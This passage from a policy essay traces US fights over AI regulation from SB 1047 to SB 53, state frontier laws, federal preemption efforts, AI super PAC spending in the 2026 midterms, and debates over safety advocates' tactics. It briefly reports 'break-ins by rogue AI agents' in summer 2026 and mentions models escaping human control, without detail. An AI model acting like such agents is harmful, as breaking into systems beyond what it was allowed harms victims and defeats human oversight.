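The attempt also lost the industry some Democratic support. Nancy Pelosi and her colleagues had helped defeat SB 1047. But a political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that a Republican ban on state laws made it awkward for national Democrats to attack another state's bill. That June, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, and neither of the state's U.S. senators took a position on it.

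### What the states passed

Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second AI safety bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe; first penalty up to 10 percent of the cost of training computing, plus damages | No duty of care; up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own safety plan |
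| Testing | Tests before release and a yearly outside audit | Companies describe their own tests; no audit |
| Disclosure | Publish the safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish the plan and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days |

The largest change is in liability. For a model that cost $200 million in computing to train, the maximum first penalty fell from $20 million to $1 million. A company still breaks the law under SB 53 if it ignores its own plan or lies about catastrophic risk, but a company that published a weak plan and followed it would generally comply.

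Trade associations also opposed SB 53, but without a campaign as large as the one in 2024. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI did not openly oppose it. The bill's smaller demands probably explain most of the difference. The leading laboratories had already published safety plans, so the law imposed little extra burden on them, and it left out the provisions they had disliked most.

The drafting process also helped SB 53. In June 2025 the experts Newsom had consulted after the veto, including Fei-Fei Li, recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener then rewrote the bill to match, which made it hard for Li to attack it or for Newsom to veto it. But the experts had also recommended less than SB 1047 would have required, so in California it is impossible to separate the effect of the drafting process from the effect of the lighter requirements.

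New York is a partial test because it had no such panel. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The industry again strongly resisted the tougher bill, and investors later paid for a campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders agreed to remove the ban on releases and bring the rest close to SB 53. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell to $1 million.

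Illinois complicates this explanation. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That is more than California required. By then, models were more capable, the public was more worried about AI, and Democratic governors had less reason to help an industry allied with Trump. But SB 315 does not make developers pay for a catastrophe either. States could require more paperwork and inspection than in 2024, but none had yet restored the liability that lost SB 1047 so many supporters.

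Wiener wrote both California bills, and Encode sponsored both. Both addressed catastrophic risks, including models that escape human control, but the second would cost companies much less.

### An order against the states

Opponents' next efforts were in Washington. In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump told them to put it in the annual defense bill. The leaders dropped that plan in early December, and *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they faced pressure from outside Congress and from their own members.

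Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states with listed laws would lose some broadband funds. Two other agencies were to explore whether existing federal powers already override some state rules.

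Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, one that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. This was an obvious concession to the people who had defeated the moratorium. But the exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

The only state law the order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against that law by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Musk had supported SB 1047, so at least one opponent of Colorado's law did not oppose all AI regulation. Two passages in the order could threaten laws like SB 53. One directed the Commerce Department to look for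 state rules that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The other asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

The administration usually complained about a "patchwork" of 50 sets of rules. When Obsolete asked for state AI laws that contradict each other, Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission technologist, replied that states use 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions are a nuisance for lawyers, but they don't make the laws contradictory. The frontier laws also differ without contradicting each other. New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident and California allows 15 days, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Small differences can add up across many states, but the companies these laws cover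 can afford to track them.

### Preemption with something attached

The Institute for Law & AI concluded after the Senate vote that any new moratorium would probably need to come with real federal policy. The 2026 proposals support this conclusion. In March the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state laws. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework as a non-binding list of recommendations. Blackburn had released her own draft two days before the framework was published. According to Alston & Bird, her draft generally followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability.

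Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a more detailed plan on 4 June. For three years, their 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

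Much of the draft came from the laws it would replace. Like SB 53, it covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It was stricter than SB 53 in places. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it required audits twice a year. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation might cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

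AI safety groups nevertheless opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

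The safety groups were giving up a lot. The draft contained tougher rules on frontier models than any state had in force, and the advocates of 2023 had asked for national rules. But AI changes a lot in three years, and Congress might not have updated the rules as models improved. The distinction between development and use is also less clear than it sounds. A state that wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide might have to regulate how companies train them, and Ball and Rozenshtein had conceded in 2024 that this kind of preemption would inevitably block some laws on use. The groups may also have been reluctant to abandon the child-safety campaigners and state officials who had helped them beat the moratorium.

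In September, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a larger trade in the Senate. Their bill would override state laws but give AI developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on reporting by Reuters. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how far this power would go.

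In outline, the Senate draft was stronger than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court to stop a release, whereas the Senate draft would have let the government act first and left the company to sue. Yet Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium, was one of the negotiators. He may have accepted such terms because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes, and therefore at least seven Democrats. Models' improved hacking abilities and that summer's break-ins by rogue AI agents had also made the danger harder to dismiss. Whatever his reasons, he was evidently willing to discuss a burdensome rule prompted by warnings of catastrophe, as long as it was federal and the states lost their power to add to it.

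*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By then Cantwell had publicly raised concerns about it, and the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

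### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that Trump could veto any such law. Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override a veto, so they will need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Trump wants preemption, and most Democrats have refused it without strong federal rules in return, which leaves them with much the same bargain that Cruz and Klobuchar failed to complete.

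The delay in passing a federal law helps the states. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and The Paypers reports that the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. Each month of delay gives companies more time to build these rules into their routines and state officials more to defend.

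## Super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

Eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, some of the moratorium's supporters launched a fund to influence the next congressional elections. They used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI safety groups soon had super PACs too, and by election day in November 2026 the safety side had spent more on federal races than the industry side.

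### Leading the Future

The industry's main fund, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to PYMNTS, half came from Andreessen Horowitz and half from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Federal filings show less. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, which probably accounts for the difference.

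The founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake collected an enormous sum, spent it against candidates who favored rules the industry disliked, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was skeptical of cryptocurrency. Much of such a fund's value comes from the threat of spending, because a legislator who expects an attack may drop a bill before the fund buys any advertisements.

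Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also Fairshake's spokesman. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, notes that Leading the Future had the same structure as Fairshake, with federal and state super PACs alongside nonprofits that campaign on issues. It backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Moore also found that one backer, the Democratic donor Ron Conway, had angrily left Fairshake in 2024 over its ads against Brown. By October 2026, according to a colleague, Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future as well.

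Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Its main demand was a single national framework that would override state laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Vlasto and his Republican co-leader, Zac Moffatt, spoke of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and called their own side "the counterforce".

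That statement comes close to the definition of a counter-mobilization. But fundraisers benefit from a frightening enemy, and the statement complained about state laws as well as the people behind them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, gave Rogelberg (2026) a narrower explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He thought the fund was a response to Anthropic's support for AI legislation. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily".

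Kovacevich probably overstates Anthropic's role. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and when the moratorium failed, the industry lost its best chance of getting Washington to block such laws. Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for the same kind of fund to support cryptocurrency, an industry that had not faced a public letter warning of extinction. The safety advocates' bills gave the firm a reason to do the same for AI, but it is harder to connect any part of the plan to the advocates' rhetoric.

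### Meta, Sacks and Public First

Meta set up two super PACs of its own to back state candidates, the American Technology Excellence Project and another for California, and put $65 million into them, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The company said it was responding to a flood of burdensome state AI bills. Quartz (2025) reported that Brian Baker, the Republican strategist who led the American Technology Excellence Project, wanted legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries".

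Meta had more at stake in those elections than AI safety. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including those for the legislature and comptroller. Meta owns data center campuses there, and officials were arguing over whether to regulate them because of the state's water shortage.

A third industry fund, Innovation Council Action, launched in March 2026 with an endorsement from David Sacks and a promise to spend $100 million on the midterms. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that the fund's super PAC had dissolved without raising or spending anything. Two of the group's three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Craft said that it was not a donor and that its employees could sit on nonprofit boards in their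 own time.

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Brad Carson, who had led Americans for Responsible Innovation's campaign against preemption, runs it. Like its rival, it has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), its priorities included more public information about AI companies, export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard.

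Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said the money was for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for policy staff and ask other donors to pay for its campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network.

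Safety donors had thus adopted the method they were fighting. By 30 June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organizers credited anger at the industry's attacks on candidates who favored regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers have an incentive to give this explanation, but the industry's best-known attack did occur during those ten days.

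### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer in the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act. When he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, Leading the Future made him its first big target. By February 2026 its side had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm put its first $450,000 into the race only after that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

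By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. About $8 million of this was against him, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's share at roughly $13 million. Rogelberg's total is $27 million because she counts $19 million from pro-safety super PACs in general, including one that belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. On either count, 60 to 70 percent of the AI money supported Bores, so the race was not simply a case of the industry outspending a critic.

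Bores lost on 23 June with 35 percent of the vote. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul backed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to help him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

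The two sides disagree about whether the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), but during the campaign he had warned that the money would deter other lawmakers (Newsday, 2026).

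Calvin is right that the attack made Bores famous, but some of his rise must have come from the $13 million to $19 million that his supporters spent. Voters may also have moved to him as they decided which candidate could beat Lasher. Kovacevich thought Public First had failed too, because it wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

Leading the Future spent money to keep Bores out of Congress and got that result, though many people expected Lasher to win anyway. Lasher, who won the seat, has much the same views on AI as Bores. When Axios asked about Bores's loss, Vlasto did not celebrate and talked about national standards with "strong and smart guardrails."

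Kovacevich pointed out that both funds were also sending a message to other politicians. That effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills legislators decided not to write. A few visible cases suggest the threat was weaker than the donors had hoped. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, denounced the super PACs and won his state Senate race the same night. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, kept running for Congress on AI safety.

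### The industry's retreat

After June, Leading the Future became cautious. Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin noted that it even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

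The advertisements often matched each district's politics. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The donors were trying to elect friendly legislators, not to persuade the public about AI.

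In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One of the fund's main donors came from Altman's company. The fund's retreat looks like a response to public opinion, but its donors were leaving, which gave it other reasons to save money.

### How much everyone spent

Published totals differ because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest figure because it adds up donations, including money the recipients had not spent.

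| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | AI-focused super PACs' spending for or against federal candidates, as reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan, from Molly White's tracker | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that need not name their donors |

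Gage's total consists of $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Even for a single race, figures can vary by source. In South Carolina's Senate race, the filings she used showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Federal totals also leave out state elections, where Meta planned to spend its $65 million.

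The industry raised much more than it spent on candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed in April to have raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the network ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the gap may be pledges that donors never paid or nonprofit spending that the trackers can't see. Bot Mutiny reports Sledge's finding that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

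### What happened in November

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and gained more than 40 House seats. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as their best result since Watergate by some measures.

Leading the Future lost every general election race that Gage classes as competitive: Darline Graham's in South Carolina, Aaron Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. Hashim counts only South Carolina as competitive, which makes the record zero wins in one race. The network also supported Jared Moskowitz, who won a Florida seat that Gage lists separately from the safe ones. Counting his race as competitive would make the record one win in four. The network did much better in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won all the races in which their preferred candidates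 were already certain to win.

This distinction matters in White's figures for Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its success rate was 91 percent overall and 56 percent in competitive races. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had been its donors' proudest achievement, also returned to the Senate after the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him.

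Public First's results split almost entirely by party. Of the nine candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won, including Wiener, who took Nancy Pelosi's old seat, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The list mixes close races with seats like Wiener's, which was certain to stay Democratic, so it doesn't give a reliable win rate for competitive races. But the network spent money on both groups for the same cause, and a candidate's party predicted the result far better than Public First's support did.

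Two newer funds appear to have done even better. Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic strategists, opposed six candidates, and all of them lost. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, opposed five candidates in the general election, and they all lost too. Gage reports this as 11 out of 11, but both funds opposed Jon Husted, the Ohio senator Brown defeated, so there were ten different candidates. Nine were Republicans running in a Democratic landslide. The landslide can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but one race is weak evidence that the funds made a difference.

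### Data centers, the landslide and AI safety

Local ballot measures provided the clearest evidence that voters disliked the AI industry, because no candidate's party was involved. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 measures, and the only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Democrats also ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers, according to *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026).

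People object to data centers because of the water and electricity they use, and because they don't want to live next to them. How someone votes on a data center ban may therefore have nothing to do with whether they worry about catastrophic risk from AI.

The most quoted number from the election comes from an NBC exit poll, in which 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, and voters could name as many factors as they liked. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) reports that economic matters concerned voters most.

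In a *New York Times*/Siena poll shortly before the election, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their choice, while 22 percent named the economy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who report the poll in *Was this the AI election?*, conclude that AI mattered mainly by adding to people's worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. That seems right, and it explains how 56 percent of voters could call AI a major factor when so few named it as their most important issue.

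Arguments about extinction reached some voters. One campaign advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might end humanity. But if many people had been voting on safety, the Republicans Public First backed should have had some protection from the landslide against their party, and most of them lost. The election is good evidence that the industry's money could not save its candidates in a bad year for Republicans, but much weaker evidence that voters sided with safety advocates on extinction, the question those advocates care about most.

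The distinction may not matter to politicians. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's funds less, and companies to soften their opposition because they must now deal with Democrats. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

### The autumn warnings

The campaign coincided with the loudest public warnings about AI since 2023, which followed the summer's break-ins by rogue AI agents and the September calls from Altman and Amodei for slower development. Early in October, *Time* published an essay on the views of Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, who put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill all humans at 50 percent, according to Newsroom America. Irving later said that AI progress should stop immediately, starting with a unilateral halt by Anthropic or OpenAI.

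Politicians now joined the debate over AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed banning superintelligent AI and called it "the existential crisis of our time". His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, received about $1 million in support from a pro-AI group and lost. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how Anthropic could warn of catastrophe while planning the largest initial public offering in history.

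Advocates also disagreed among themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop improving their models or to keep the most responsible developers ahead. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was glad that Amodei had proposed a slower pace but complained that he seemed unwilling to go first. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

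Some opponents responded as they had before. Sacks argued that companies asking the government to coordinate a slowdown were seeking regulatory capture, and Innovation Council Action repeated the argument. But the new warnings in October did not bring in a surge of donations like the one that launched Leading the Future. That group's donors had stopped giving before the warnings, so the warnings cannot have caused them to stop. A few weeks is too short to tell whether they will give again.

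On 30 November, Brockman and Altman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This response was surprising because Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a fund that attacked the sponsor of a far milder law.

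He may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents or his employees' revolt. He may also see no contradiction, since a company can accept a limit that binds all its rivals and still object to separate rules in fifty states.

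## Did the manner of the advocacy set off the backlash?

Opponents of AI safety rules complained both about how advocates behaved and about what they wanted, and the balance between these complaints varied from one dispute to the next.

| Case | Date | Stated grievance | Interest at stake | Political ally | Conduct or demands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | From 2022 | Safety advocates want central control of technology | Little at first, later the founders' AI companies | None at first | Both |
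| Andreessen Horowitz | 2023–24 | Panic, censorship, rules that favor big companies | Investments in AI and cryptocurrency | Trump, from July 2024 | Both |
| Attacks on advisers and nonprofits | 2023–26 | Hidden money and influence | OpenAI's restructuring in one case, often unclear | Ted Cruz, David Sacks | Mostly conduct |
| SB 1047 | 2024 | Liability, harm to open models | Costs to developers and investors | Newsom, Pelosi and other Democrats | Mostly demands |
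| Biden's order | 2023–25 | Overreach, censorship, burdens on innovation | Reporting duties for large developers | Trump, Republican officials | Mostly demands |
| State AI laws | 2024–26 | A patchwork of rules | Cost of state rules of every kind | Trump, Cruz | Demands |
| Super PACs | 2025–26 | State laws that slow innovation | The same, plus Meta's data centers | Candidates in both parties | Mostly demands |

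In every case, people with money in AI eventually joined the opposition, and in most cases politicians helped them. Complaints about advocates' conduct were most prominent in the attacks on advisers and in the early statements of effective accelerationists and Marc Andreessen, made before there was a bill to fight. In the biggest campaigns, which were against SB 1047, state laws and pro-regulation candidates, opponents talked mostly about liability and cost.

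This counts against the view that the advocates' manner provoked the opposition, but it doesn't settle the matter. A lobbyist who despises "doomers" will still talk to legislators about compliance costs, because that works better. Early resentment may also have motivated donors to fund later campaigns. Andreessen compared safety advocates to an apocalyptic cult in 2023 and later gave $25 million to an election fund. But his firm had already given to a similar fund for cryptocurrency, where AI safety advocates weren't an issue.

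### Seeking power

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, prefers to hire people who share its worries, and tries to keep model weights private. Ngo thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short, and have concentrated on winning over elites.

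Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone wants power for a good cause or for its own sake, because both kinds of people would do many of the same things. When people gather power, societies therefore tend to resist them without waiting to find out what it is for. Ngo's examples of this resistance include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the accelerationist movement's defense of open-source AI.

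His argument is more about organization than tone. A group could write mild open letters and still alarm people by paying for advisers in senators' offices. The history of effective accelerationism fits this argument better than it fits a complaint about the pause letter, because the movement's founders were already worried in 2022 about what effective altruists would do with their money.

Some readers objected that asking a government to regulate AI gives the person asking almost no power. Ngo replied that most safety proposals would let safety people decide which models companies may release. The first draft of SB 1047 partly supports him, because it gave academic and nonprofit experts a say in what counted as safe practice. But Scott Wiener removed that clause before Andreessen Horowitz, Google and OpenAI publicly opposed the bill. If they had mainly feared the advocates' power, removing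 the clause should have reduced their opposition more than it did.

AI companies seek far more power than their critics do. Ngo conceded this and called it a big reason people distrust the companies, but he thought everybody already took it into account. Several readers found that hard to accept from an OpenAI employee. His job doesn't make him wrong, but the objection is serious, because if people resist whoever is gathering power, they should have organized mainly against the companies. By 2026 many had, in votes against data centers and in campaigns that made an issue of the industry's super PACs. Ngo's theory explains that reaction well. It explains a campaign by Meta and Andreessen Horowitz much less well, because they were not protecting society from concentrated power. It better fits the open-source researchers who opposed SB 1047, because they had little power themselves and depended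 on models that others might stop publishing.

Another reader compared AI safety with environmentalism, which tries to make polluters pay for the damage they do. On this view, some backlash was inevitable however tactfully environmentalists behaved, because people dislike new costs.

### Too closed or too public?

Ngo wanted advocates to spend more effort on informing the public. Anton Leicht thought that one popular way of doing so, building a mass movement, would make matters worse. He wrote *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, when safety groups were starting to discuss the idea.

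Leicht argues that most voters who dislike AI are worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. To recruit them, organizers of such a movement would need to appeal to those worries, and the new members might then take the movement in that direction. Leicht also argues that safety policy has to change as the technology does, while movements keep the same demands. A movement built on pausing at GPT-4's level of ability would already have had an obsolete demand in 2025.

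His other worry was that organizing would make genuine support look fake. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, he argued, senators believed the public anger was real, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. If safety donors had spent the previous year organizing populist conservatives, Cruz could have dismissed the phone calls as a paid campaign.

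Leicht also feared that moderate groups would suffer for the behavior of radical ones. He cited research suggesting that radical activists can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly separate, which is difficult when they share donors. The Center for AI Safety had a minor problem of this kind. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, it parted with John Sherman, a former television producer, a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the language.

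These are good reasons for caution, but Leicht was predicting what a movement would do, and a movement that barely existed in 2025 can't have caused the opposition of 2023 and 2024. His preferred alternative didn't offer much protection either. He recommended narrow groups with a real constituency and named Encode, the youth-led group, as an excellent example, but OpenAI subpoenaed Encode anyway.

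Transformer argues nearly the opposite. It says the field worked behind closed doors for too long, which made it look secretive to both parties and left lobbyists and populists to shape public debate. Some insiders agree. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, the main complaints were that it was too insular and relied too much on theoretical arguments.

Opponents have attacked both quiet work and public campaigning. In 2023 critics described a hidden network of advisers. Once the field began paying for videos and other public outreach, Andreessen dismissed such efforts as "propaganda" backed by "unaccountable dark money". Fuller disclosure would have weakened both charges. Switching approaches alone would probably have replaced one charge with the other.

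### Helping to create the industry

Daniel Filan, a researcher in the 17-person survey, criticized the role that people worried about AI had played in founding major AI companies. He said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Landau-Taylor, whose essay attacks the "doomers" by name, bases much of his case on the same history.

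Landau-Taylor's main complaint is that the advocates sped up the technology they feared. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel also funded. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the community in 2013 whether raising awareness of powerful AI might inspire people to build it faster. Both said this was plausible, but neither seemed very interested in the question.

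He expected governments to make the same mistake. He argued that officials who became convinced that AI would decide humanity's future would pay to develop it for the military rather than stop it. So far this has only partly happened. By 2026 the National Security Agency was using classified tests on AI models, but private companies were still building the models and took part in the tests voluntarily.

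If Landau-Taylor is right about the history, advocates contributed to the later opposition by helping to create a company with a great deal to lose, and better manners in 2023 could not have undone that. OpenAI fits this account well, since it opposed SB 1047 and its president helped fund Leading the Future. Anthropic fits badly, since it was the laboratory closest to the safety movement and funded the other side. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, the most persistent opponents, owed the movement little, and their interests would have been much the same if somebody else had made the first popular chatbot.

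### A law about discrimination

If talk of extinction provoked the industry, a costly AI law unrelated to extinction should have met less resistance. Colorado passed one in May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. The Colorado AI Act was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required developers to document their systems' risks, and businesses using those systems to assess the risks and tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision. Each violation could cost up to $20,000. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, broadly supported the law.

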